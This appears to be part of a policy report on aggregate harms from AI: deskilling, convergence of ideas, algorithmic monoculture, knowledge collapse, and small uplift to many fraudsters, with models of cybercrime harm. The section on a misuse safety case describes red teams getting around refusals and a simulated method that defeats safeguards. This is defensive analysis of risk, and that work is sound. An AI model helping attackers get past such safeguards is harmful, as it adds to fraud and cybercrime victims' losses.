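A provider has some control over this state. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people used AI more when help was easier to get, and those who asked for help did worse after they lost access to AI. A provider might therefore preserve more of its users' skill by making them try a step before getting help.

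The provider's ordinary records won't reveal the hazard, because they contain only assisted work. In the proof course, better homework was not accompanied by better exam results. Researchers need to test people without AI and make sure that they don't use it during the test. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the participants who were told not to use AI used it anyway. Once almost everyone uses AI, researchers will also have no similar group without it for comparison, and will have to rely on results from earlier years.

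There is little sign that providers are looking for this hazard. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched for keywords in the technical documents of seven leading AI model families from 2022 to 2025 and found that deskilling and addiction got much less attention than topics such as hate speech or cyberattacks. They found no papers on deskilling at the leading AI conferences they searched. A keyword search will miss work that uses other words. Like Li and colleagues, Chalkidis and Søgaard think slow changes in users get less attention partly because such changes are hard to identify.

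#### A profession

Of the three candidate hazards, only the one for a profession describes the shortage itself. It generalises the earlier hazard about accountants, where N was 200, calculated by dividing the urgent work by the amount one person could do.

That figure needs an allowance for time. Gan and Gan point out that new training takes a while to have any effect, and people continue to lose skill in the meantime. Suppose 10% of the practised accountants lapse every quarter, and retraining takes four quarters to produce anyone who counts. The number shrinks three times before help arrives, so to have 200 accountants left the region must start with

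200 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 274

A professional body that waited until the number fell to 200 would already be in trouble.

Regulators in other fields already control skill in roughly this way. Gan and Gan report that a licensed operator of an American nuclear reactor must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to remain active, or else complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. American airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. These rules cover each person's practice, so to prevent the hazard a regulator would also need to set a minimum number of people who keep in practice. Regulators may also lack data on practice. In 2016 government auditors found that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often pilots flew manually.

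A licensing body can estimate how many people in a profession are skilled by testing a random sample of them without AI. In a profession of 10,000, testing 400 would give the share who pass to within about five percentage points. For colonoscopy, Norway already has a national registry that records how often doctors find polyps. To use it for this purpose, the registry would have to mark which procedures used AI, and some doctors would have to keep working without AI.

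The threshold is harder to set. It is easiest for outages, because an employer can often estimate how much work will be urgent. For supervision, N depends on how much of the AI's output an expert needs to look at. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a day to its software and an engineer can investigate two of them unaided. If 1% of the changes need investigating, the company needs five engineers, and if 10% do, it needs 50. The true share depends on the AI's errors, including the ones nobody has noticed, and it may change with every new model, so a company that chose 50 to be cautious would still be guessing.

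An analyst cannot calculate N for broad abilities such as critical thinking, because there is no particular task to test and no workload to divide. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) discusses whether effects on individuals' autonomy could accumulate until they cross thresholds with wider consequences for society. It calls this possibility highly speculative and says that researchers lack methods to detect or measure such aggregate effects. An analyst could still write "too few people can think critically without AI", but "too few" would be no more exact than "unsafe".

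## Convergence of beliefs, writing and ideas

Unlike a loss of skill, a loss of variety can't be detected by testing people or their work one at a time, because variety is a property of a set. In an example from *Echoes in AI* (2025), GPT-4 is given the first part of a short story by Kafka and writes several continuations. Each counts as novel when judged alone, but human readers find them conventional and much like one another, whereas Kafka's own ending is unusual.

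### Measuring how alike a set is

A common measure of convergence is average pairwise similarity. A program called an embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A researcher calculates it for every pair of texts and takes the average.

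Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose three pupils write stories, and the numbers show how much each story is about the sea and how much it is about family:

- Ana: (1, 0)
- Ben: (0.8, 0.6)
- Cara: (0, 1)

These lists all have length 1, so the similarity of two stories is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. That gives 0.8 for Ana and Ben, 0 for Ana and Cara, and 0.6 for Ben and Cara, for an average of 0.47.

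Now suppose Cara asks an AI assistant for an idea and writes a different story, (0.96, 0.28). It is better than her old one, but its similarity is 0.96 to Ana's story and 0.94 to Ben's, so the average similarity in the class rises to 0.90. A teacher who read only Cara's new story could not detect this rise. If Ana and Ben had both written purely about family, the same new story would have lowered the average from 1 to 0.52.

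How diverse a model's answers appear depends on which differences the measure counts. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that diversity is meaningful only relative to a chosen context. A model can use a wide vocabulary and still keep making the same point.

There are three kinds of evidence about convergence, which people often confuse. They concern whether AI models give similar answers, whether the writing of people who use AI becomes more alike, and whether people's beliefs become more alike, and each of these could happen without the next.

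### How alike the models' answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, the largest study of models' answers, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests based on ones that people had sent to chatbots. Each model answered each request 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. For example, when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

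These numbers are much higher than the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues found for random pairs of answers, partly because most of those pairs answered different requests. Any two people who describe an iPhone case will write more similar texts than a pair in which one describes an iPhone case and the other invents a religion. Jiang and colleagues say in the current version of the paper that the random pairs are not a matched baseline.

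In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) sought a fairer comparison by picking pairs of answers from Jiang and colleagues' data that responded to the same request but expressed different ideas. For example, one answer compares time to a river and the other compares it to a thief. These pairs still had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Among all pairs of answers to the same request, about 61% scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat themselves, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request.

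Jiang and colleagues reported that models' metaphors for time formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues examined 2,150 answers that Jiang's team shared with them and found the river in 90% and weaving in only 3%. The rest used many rarer metaphors. The river also appeared in about 80% of 750 answers from a newer set of models.

The models often compare time to a river, but people have done so since Heraclitus. The models might have lost variety that people have, or they might be accurately reproducing how people write. Finding out requires human answers to the same request, which neither team has. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but gave up because they suspected that most of the "human" answers came from AI.

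*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) summarises three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev (2024), which found that essays by people added two to eight times as much to a collection's diversity as essays by GPT-4. Rios-Sialer also cites studies in which training models to be helpful and safe reduced their conceptual variety. Together, these studies make a fairly strong case that models' answers vary less than people's, but GPT-4 is an old model, so the size of the gap today is uncertain.

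### What happens to people's own writing

A model's uniform answers don't necessarily lead to uniform writing, because people don't have to copy them. The best-known test of this is Doshi and Hauser's (2024) *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, in which 293 people wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, another could get one story idea from GPT-4, and a third could get up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had received help.

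| | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty, compared with writing alone | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness, compared with writing alone | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (scale of 0 to 100) | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

"Usefulness" here means roughly how publishable the story was. The least creative writers gained most from the ideas, and the most creative gained little.

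The rise in similarity is statistically clear but small. It is less than one point out of 100, but the scores of stories written without AI spanned only 8.1 points, so the rise is about a tenth of that range. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer is better off with AI while the stories as a group become less varied. The experiment assigned access to AI at random, so it is good evidence of cause and effect for very short stories based on one model's suggestions.

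In another experiment, which *Echoes in AI* cites, each person who had AI help produced ideas as varied as those of people without it, but the ideas of the whole AI-assisted group were significantly less varied. Someone who looked only at each person's ideas separately could easily miss the effect.

How people use AI also affects whether their writing converges. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024) measured how similar stories were in genre. The similarity score was 0.532 without AI and about 0.59 when people left the ideas and the outline to the AI. When people contributed to both, the scores were 0.533 and 0.527, not significantly different from the score without AI. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated Doshi and Hauser's experiment with plots from ten AI personas instead of one standard prompt.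 Its results suggest that the loss of variety comes from giving everyone the same assistant rather than from AI itself.

Style may converge as well as content. *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI writing assistants pushed people's writing towards Western styles. The paper raises the same concern about websites that people make by describing them to an AI. In one example, the AI produced a sparse layout for a Japanese site and justified it as a cultural preference, although Japanese web design tends to be dense with information. The paper analyses what could go wrong but doesn't measure how often it happens.

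*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that existing studies cover only a few fixed combinations of AI system, task and users. These experiments show that AI can make people's writing more alike, but not that the writing people publish has become more alike.

### Whether beliefs converge

The evidence about beliefs is less direct. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which writing with an AI model significantly affected people's opinions, but opinions can change without converging.

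Suppose three people rate a policy 2, 5 and 8 out of 10. If an assistant moves each of them up by one point, they end at 3, 6 and 9 and disagree as much as before. If it moves each of them halfway towards 5, they end at 3.5, 5 and 6.5, and their disagreement halves. Two assistants that pushed their users in opposite directions could increase disagreement. To detect convergence, researchers would have to compare the spread of opinion among people who use AI with the spread among similar people who don't, because a change in the average doesn't show whether opinions have moved closer together.

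The evidence for convergence is fairly strong for models' answers, moderate for what people write with AI help in experiments, and weak for what people believe.

### When a more accurate tool lowers the total

Even if people do converge, we still need to identify what they lose by it, and for some decisions this can be done precisely. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that two firms can both become worse off by adopting the same tool, even if it is more accurate than what they used before and nothing malfunctions.

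In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates, either with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. One firm, chosen at random, hires its top candidate first, and the other then hires the highest-ranked person left.

A simplified version has three candidates, worth 10, 6 and 1 to whoever hires them. An evaluator usually ranks them correctly but puts the best candidate last 20% of the time. The shared tool makes the same mistake only 5% of the time. With separate evaluators, the two firms miss the best candidate only if both evaluators rank her last, which happens in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. With the shared tool, they miss her in 5% of cases and hire the candidate worth 1 instead.

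The average value of one firm's hire is then:

| This firm uses | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 7.820 | 7.655 |
| The shared tool | 8.255 | 7.775 |

Each firm does better with the tool whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it, and each gets 7.775 instead of the 7.820 it had before. The firms have lost their second chance to catch a mistake, as did the committee whose members all took one tool's advice.

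With these numbers, the trap exists only if the tool errs between 4% and about 7% of the time. If it errs less than 4% of the time, both firms end up better off than before. If it errs more than about 7% of the time, a firm whose competitor has adopted the tool does better by keeping its own evaluator. So this harm could disappear as tools improve.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem needs two conditions. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the top candidate, a ranking's first choice must still be better, on average, than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking. Some standard models of ranking errors always meet these conditions. In another, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in one case with 15 candidates, sharing is better.

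The losses in their worked examples are modest. With three candidates, sharing the algorithm reduces the total value by about 4%. With three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026; a different Kleinberg) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that, for any number of firms and tools, the total value is at least half of the best possible even if firms choose their tools selfishly. They find this reassuring, although losing half of the value would be a disaster for most industries. The proof assumes that no candidate has negative value, and that rankings are more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If a tool is systematically biased against good candidates, the loss can be much greater.

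### Using up shared knowledge

Acemoglu and colleagues model a feedback harm. When a doctor works through a difficult case, she learns about her patient and also adds a little to general medical knowledge. Her reward comes almost entirely from treating the patient. If an AI system gives her the diagnosis, she can sensibly put in less effort, and medicine loses her small contribution.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce the process to one line:

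next year's knowledge = (1 − δ) × this year's knowledge + λ × effort

Here δ is the share of general knowledge that goes out of date each year, and λ is how much a unit of effort adds. Suppose 10% goes out of date and effort adds 0.08 a year, with knowledge measured from 0 to 1. Knowledge then settles at 0.8, where the losses equal the additions. If people halve their effort because AI answers their questions, it gradually falls to 0.4.

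General knowledge may keep declining. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, facts about a particular case are useless without general knowledge to interpret them, so people have less reason to make an effort as general knowledge declines. Whether knowledge collapses completely depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. The threshold is an elasticity of 4, at which a 10% fall in the reward leads people to cut their effort by about a third (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

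If people respond less strongly than that, more accurate AI lowers general knowledge but doesn't destroy it as long as the AI's accuracy is finite. If they respond more strongly, there is a tipping point, and a society that starts below it loses all its general knowledge in the long run. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and past some level of accuracy, a society loses all its general knowledge wherever it starts. Under one further technical assumption, welfare is therefore highest when AI is only moderately accurate.

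Several assumptions drive this result, and critics have attacked most of them:

- Nobody has measured the elasticity in the setting that matters. Kallel and El Louadi call it the pivotal unknown, and think it probably differs between fields. Professional standards could keep doctors learning even when they don't strictly need to.
- In the basic model, AI adds nothing to general knowledge. That is hard to accept when, as Acemoglu and colleagues say themselves, AI has helped scientists design new proteins. They also analyse a version in which AI does add knowledge. The main results survive unless AI can fully replace human effort, but the worst outcome then leaves some knowledge intact.
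- People who save effort on one problem might spend it on a harder one and add more to shared knowledge than before. Kallel and El Louadi say the mechanism would fail if this turned out to be systematic.
- Each generation is replaced all at once by an identical one. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real generations overlap, and argues that including older people who pass on what they know would change the model's central results.

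The most relevant data come from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites and with places where access to ChatGPT was restricted. This fits the model's first step, in which people stop reasoning in public. But Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may now be working out the same problems in private chats and company wikis, where researchers can't count them. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a 2026 paper on the effects of AI that aims to save people effort, describes the decline in contributions as something researchers speculate about.

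### The case for agreeing

Convergence is often good. If 60% of parents know the right dose of a medicine for their child and a few years later 95% do, their beliefs have become more alike and fewer children get hurt. A similarity score would also rise if 95% came to believe in the same wrong dose. To use the score as evidence of harm, researchers must also measure whether the shared belief is true.

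In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, pooling what people have learned always raises welfare, which supports this point. But the way people pool it may matter. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, uses another model to show that specialised local AI systems improve learning in every environment studied, and that replacing them with a single global system worsens learning on at least one subject.

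Other things besides AI also make people alike. A national curriculum gives every pupil the same set books, and millions of people used to watch the same evening news. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention standardised tests as another reason employers make similar decisions. An analyst should count only the difference that AI makes, as with people who would have been ill without ChatGPT. Someone who used to take the first result from a search engine may get at least as much variety from a chatbot.

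Models can also give more varied answers than they do by default. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models with five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, such as asking for one from an unexpected domain. The most common idea made up 48% of the classifiable answers to the plain request and about 35% of those to the strongest rewordings. A provider could add such instructions itself, without users having to do anything.

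### Writing the hazard

An analyst who took one provider's service as the system could write:

*On a fixed list of open-ended requests, the assistant's answers to different users are more alike than different people's own answers.*

Convergence is a state of the whole service, since a single answer can't converge. Defining it by comparison with people avoids the word "excessively". It is a state to prevent, because an assistant can do its job while giving different users different ideas. One environment in which it could do harm is a class where every pupil uses the assistant for the same essay. The provider has plenty of control over convergence, since it can vary its instructions to the model or use several personas. Shin and colleagues suggest that the assistant should question the user's assumptions and offer alternatives before it produces anything.

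For this comparison, the provider needs answers that people wrote without AI, so it would have to use old texts or watch people write. It also has to choose requests for which variety is welcome, which rules out questions such as the right dose of a medicine.

A similar hazard for a whole country's beliefs would still lack a known safe level, and no provider could control it. A government might come closer to controlling it, but many people would worry more about a government managing the variety of its citizens' opinions than they do about chatbots.

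Hazards based on the two models are easier to define. For hiring, an analyst could write "most employers in this market rely on the same ranking", which a regulator could check by asking employers what they use. For shared knowledge, the hazard would be "general knowledge is below the tipping point". In the model, the tipping point is an exact quantity, and falling below it leads to the loss by definition. In reality, nobody knows where it is or whether it exists. Controlling this hazard would also require drastic measures. According to a policy summary from the MIT Stone Center, the model implies a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy.

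The variety of a provider's outputs can differ from the variety of people's beliefs at several points, but the provider will be tempted to measure the variety of its outputs as a proxy.

People may not use the variety they are offered. In Doshi and Hauser's study, writers who could ask AI for up to five ideas instead of one still produced stories that were more alike than those of people who wrote alone.

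A provider also can't see what its competitors' users receive. Suppose two providers have equal numbers of users, and each hands out four essay outlines in equal shares. Two users of the same provider have a 25% chance of getting the same outline. If the providers' outlines are all different, two people picked at random from the two providers' combined users have a 12.5% chance of a match. If both providers use the same four, the chance is 25%. Each provider would measure 25% among its own users in both cases. Jiang and colleagues found similarity between different companies' models, which makes the second case a real possibility.

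A provider could also meet its target on this measure without exposing users to more ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues' rewordings made the answers much more varied as measured by the embeddings, but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas, so a provider could meet the target largely by changing the wording. It could also tell each user what that user already believes. Its outputs would then be as varied as the population's views, but its users might never meet an opinion they didn't already hold.

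## Small amounts of help to many malicious users

Fraud is easier to count than similarity because each fraud has a victim and costs money. It becomes an aggregate harm when an AI assistant gives a little help to many fraudsters. The assistant might correct the grammar of an email or translate it, as it routinely does for honest businesses.

### Uplift for a query, a person and a population

Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to do something, here to cause harm, that comes from using an AI system. An analyst can measure it at three levels:

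- **One query:** how much a single answer raises the chance that an attempt succeeds.
- **One actor:** how much all of the assistant's help adds to what one person can do.
- **A population:** how much more harm all the actors do in total.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) measure AI's effect on a single actor. They divide how well people do a task with AI by how well they do it with ordinary tools such as search engines. A ratio of 1 means AI adds nothing. If nobody can do the task without AI, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign of a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny.

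For a population, the simplest calculation is

extra harm = attempts × rise in the chance of success × damage per success

Suppose fraudsters make 200,000 attempts a year and one in 1,000 succeeds. With AI help, the chance of success rises from 0.10% to 0.11%, or by 0.01 percentage points. That gives

200,000 × 0.0001 = 20 extra successes

If each costs the victim $5,000, the extra harm is $100,000 a year.

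For one fraudster, the ratio is only 1.1, and companies have mostly looked for much larger effects. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), an early OpenAI framework proposed a threshold at which AI more than doubles an attacker's productivity, and the AI company Magic set one at a tenfold cut in the cost of attacks. Trials would also miss a ratio of 1.1, because detecting a rise from 0.10% to 0.11% with the statistical power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend would require about 2.7 million attempts in each group.

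Records of the frauds don't show which 20 were extra either, because the fraudster used the assistant in all 220 successful ones, including the 200 that would have succeeded without it. Even the yearly total may not show the increase, because chance alone would typically move it by about 14 in either direction.

AI may also make attempts cheaper, so that fraudsters make more of them. If attempts rise to 300,000, 330 succeed, 130 more than before AI. An analyst who studied only the chance of success would miss most of that increase, because it comes from the extra attempts.

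### Why this harm is mostly additive

The extra frauds are separate events, and 20 of them do about 20 times as much harm as one, so an analyst can add up their harm over attempts, just as fleet risk is added up over flight hours. In the example, the expected extra harm is 50 cents per attempt, which anyone assessing one conversation could reasonably ignore. Hazard methods can represent the harm if the model includes the number of users.

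The harm is mostly, but not entirely, additive. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) points out that a large enough increase in online crime could strain defences and erode trust in digital systems, which would be a threshold or feedback harm. Some other effects make the total less than additive. Fraudsters compete for victims, and someone who has already lost their savings to one can't lose them to another.

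AI also helps the people who try to stop fraud. If better filters blocked one in ten of the 220 successful frauds, 198 would remain, fewer than before AI. To find the net effect, an analyst has to estimate how much AI helps both the people committing fraud and the people trying to stop it.

### A safety case that counts the attackers

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) includes the number of attempts in its argument from the start. It describes a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help novices cause some large-scale harm. The developer has to show that, with safeguards such as refusals, monitoring and account bans, the assistant adds less than a set amount to the expected harm. The developer pays a red team to try to get around the safeguards and records how long the team takes to get harmful requests answered.

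The developer then calculates

uplift = harm with the safeguarded assistant − harm with no assistant

Each of the two harms equals the number of attempts a year, times the damage per success, times the average chance of success. That chance depends on how long an attacker keeps trying, so the average has to include both attackers who soon give up and those who persist. Safeguards lower the average chance by using up attackers' time.

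In a simplified example with invented numbers, a thousand people a year attempt some crime. Half of them give up after four weeks and the other half after 20.

| | Chance of success in 4 weeks | Chance of success in 20 weeks | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 1.0% | 5 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 0.2% | 3.0% | 16 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 1.2% | 6 |

The safeguards cut the uplift from 11 successes a year to one.

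Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their calculation. They say some are false, but that a developer can make all of them err on the side of caution. One is that the number of attempts is fixed, which leaves out anyone who turns to crime because AI has made it easier. Another is that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks. This may be reasonable for a few determined novices attempting something difficult, but not for fraud, which can take an afternoon. Experts estimate the number of attempts and the damage per success, and Clymer and colleagues describe the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

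The time attackers need also determines how quickly the developer has to react. Clymer and colleagues simulated the release of a method that completely defeated the safeguards. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, so a developer that could fix the problem or restrict access within one month would act in time. Quick frauds could do much of their damage within that month.

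### Models of AI-assisted cybercrime

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, split the number of attempts into two factors:

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The nine models of this kind cover attacks ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In such a model, if 10 attackers each made 200 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeeded, and each success did $1 million of damage, the yearly harm would be $100 million.

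Murray and colleagues then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had unrestricted use of AI. With the best AI available in late 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine models, and it rose most in phishing. No single factor was responsible across all the models.

The weakest inputs are the estimates of how many attackers there are, how many attempts they make and how much damage they do. Experts disagreed much more about these than about the chance of success. Attackers don't publish this information, and victims often don't disclose it either. The uncertainty about attempts matters because a small uplift adds up to a large total harm only over many attempts.

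The estimates for eight of the nine models also came from a language model playing five invented cybersecurity experts. Human experts provided estimates only for the remaining model, which covered ransomware attacks on small firms. When Murray and colleagues compared the two methods on the ransomware model, the human experts' estimates of the increase in harm were much higher, in some cases more than ten times as high. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

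Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to cover all cybercrime, using ten kinds of attack. For phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI, of which 10% succeed at a cost of $10,000 each. They then suppose that anyone can use a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. This adds 20% more attempts, which succeed 12% of the time:

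16,000,000 × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

Anterola and colleagues estimate that AI adds $67.9 billion a year to the harm from all ten kinds of attack, with 73% of the increase coming from common, low-value crimes such as phishing. They chose the numbers for each kind of attack so that the harm without AI would total $500 billion, and they say the large share from low-value crime is a modelling choice. That share is therefore weak evidence that small harms to many people matter more than spectacular attacks.

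The $19.2 billion includes only harm from the added attempts. If the existing phishers also used AI and their success rate rose from 10% to 12%, the extra harm from phishing would be $35.2 billion. On the other hand, the model includes no benefit to defenders from AI. If AI defences prevented 75% of the extra harm from low-value crime, the total for all ten kinds of attack would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion.

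The $500 billion baseline comes from Lukosiute and colleagues, who give a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. On their central estimate, AI would add $1 billion of harm if it increased cybercrime by 0.2%, and $100 billion if it increased it by 20%. They conclude that the data on damages are too poor to detect such increases directly.

The worldwide estimate relies on poor data. For example, a British survey asked businesses how much their most disruptive incident of the year had cost, but not the total for all their incidents. Lukosiute and colleagues multiplied the answer by three to get a yearly total, and say they are highly uncertain about the true multiplier. Using four would raise their worldwide estimate by about $67 billion, almost exactly the amount Anterola and colleagues attribute to AI.

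Crime reports can't settle the question, because most losses seem to go unreported. *Tracking the unseen* (2026), by the UN's crime research institute, UNICRI, puts losses reported to the FBI at over $16 billion in 2024 and cites an estimate of $442 billion for scams worldwide. *‘What a fool I was’* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026) gives a record $15.9 billion in reported scam losses, compared with estimates of more than $500 billion a year. With gaps this large, reported losses could rise because there is more fraud or because more victims come forward. Bengio and colleagues find that AI-assisted fraud and similar crimes are well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

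### A budget over many queries

The calculations so far have taken the help each person gets as given. But answers that a provider permits one at a time can combine into something it would have refused to provide. Checking each answer separately won't prevent this, because each one passes.

Differential privacy, a method from data privacy research, offers a precise way to handle a similar problem. Suppose a hospital answers statistical questions about its patients. Each answer reveals very little about any one patient, but enough answers could expose someone. Under differential privacy, the hospital adds random noise to each answer to limit how much it can reveal. Adding or removing one patient's record can then change the probability of any given answer by at most a factor of e^ε, where the number ε (epsilon) sets the limit. If ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.105, a change of about 10%.

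When the hospital answers several queries, the limits "simply add up", as *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning* (2017) puts it. This is basic composition. For 100 queries,

100 × 0.1 = 10

A total of 10 allows a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, which is hardly any protection.

In 2010 Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved a result called advanced composition, which gives a lower total for long series of queries. It relies on the fact that an answer's noise sometimes hides more than the worst case allows for, so the worst case rarely happens 100 times in a row. In exchange, the hospital accepts a small probability δ (delta) that, roughly speaking, the guarantee fails. For k queries, the total is

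ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ)) + k × ε × (e^ε − 1)

With 100 queries, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, this is 4.80 + 1.05, or about 5.9. The factor falls from 22,000 to about 350.

| Queries at ε = 0.1 | Basic composition | Advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 25.7 |

For ten queries, basic composition gives the lower total. Both methods give upper limits, so the hospital can use whichever is lower. Advanced composition is still somewhat pessimistic, with totals about 30–40% above the best possible limit in the comparisons in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015). *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) shows that the accumulation is real by proving an exact limit and constructing a series of answers that reaches it.

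The hospital can therefore set a privacy budget in advance and keep a running total. With a budget of 1 and basic composition, it can answer ten queries at 0.1 each. It must then refuse the eleventh, even if that query would reveal no more than the first. In hazard analysis, "total privacy loss exceeds 1" is a hazard even though no single answer is, because it is a measurable state of the whole system that the hospital can prevent.

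An AI provider could keep a similar account of the help it gives each user on a dangerous subject. But the privacy theorems apply because ε is a proven limit on what each answer reveals, and nobody has a comparable measure of practical help. Such help may also not be additive. Nine pieces of advice could be nearly useless until someone gets the tenth, so a sum of nine small scores would give little warning. Honest users would use up the budget too, since a chemistry teacher may well ask more questions about chemicals than a criminal does.

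### What one provider cannot see

A budget also works only if every query counts against it. If five hospitals hold records on the same patients and each allows a loss of 1, the total loss could reach 5. Similarly, someone who divides their questions among five AI services could stay within the limit at each. No provider can see its users' conversations elsewhere, and if people run a model on their own computers, there may be no provider with any records.

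Providers have a similar difficulty with the population sum. If fraudsters divide their 200,000 attempts equally among five assistants, each assistant accounts for four of the 20 extra successes. Its provider may see some of the requests but will rarely learn whether a fraud succeeded, let alone whether it would have succeeded without AI.

The total also depends on what each provider compares itself with. Suppose the five assistants are equally useful to fraudsters, who can easily switch between them. If one provider withdrew its assistant, its users would go to the other four and commit just as many frauds. Each provider could then truthfully report that its assistant adds no frauds, given that the others exist. Each is like the walker who points out that the other 299 people would have killed the lawn anyway. The five reports would add up to zero, although the assistants together cause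 20 extra frauds a year, each of which adds to the harm.

Vaccaro and colleagues avoid this by comparing AI with conventional tools instead of with rival AI systems, so the 20 frauds remain in the total whichever assistant the fraudsters use. But no single provider could prevent them. Anterola and colleagues quote Google DeepMind as saying that its safety framework will reduce risk effectively for society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. If four of the five providers in the example added perfect safeguards, the fraudsters could all move to the fifth.

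## How finance, medicine and environmental law draw the boundary around a population

A group of banks, drug companies or railway builders can each act reasonably and together cause a harm that none of them could detect from its own records. Regulators have had decades to deal with this, and some have drawn the boundary around a whole banking system, everyone a drug might affect, or all the projects that change one valley. How well this works seems to depend more on what the regulator can measure and control inside the boundary than on the boundary's size.

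Nancy Leveson, who later co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, argues for a wide boundary in *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011). In her example, a chemical plant's designers can't stop people from building houses next to it, but a local government can do so through zoning laws and can also plan an evacuation. Leveson thinks analysts should study this larger system because a measure outside the plant may prevent deaths at less cost than any change to the plant.

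### Banks that are each prudent

Regulators have traditionally tried to make each bank safe. A bank has to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, so that the owners bear any losses before the depositors do. Andrew Crockett calls this approach micro-prudential in *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (2000). Crockett, who was head of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, was warning bank supervisors that a system made up of sound banks might still be unsound.

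The fallacy of composition is the mistake of assuming that whatever is true of each part is true of the whole. In a recession, for example, it makes sense for a bank to lend more cautiously. But if every bank does so, businesses can't borrow, the recession gets worse, and more of the banks' existing customers fail to repay.

Prudent selling can do even more damage. Suppose 50 banks each own $10 billion of the same bonds, and every $1 billion sold lowers the price by 0.2%. A bank that sells $1 billion to reduce its risk loses only about $18 million on the $9 billion it keeps. If all 50 banks do the same, the price falls by 10% and each loses $900 million on what it keeps. The bonds now look riskier, so the banks have a reason to sell again. Persaud (2009), in *Macro-Prudential Regulation*, describes this spiral and points out that much regulation encouraged banks to sell assets when they began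 to look risky. He also notes that the banks at the centre of the 2008 crisis, such as Royal Bank of Scotland and Citigroup, were highly regulated.

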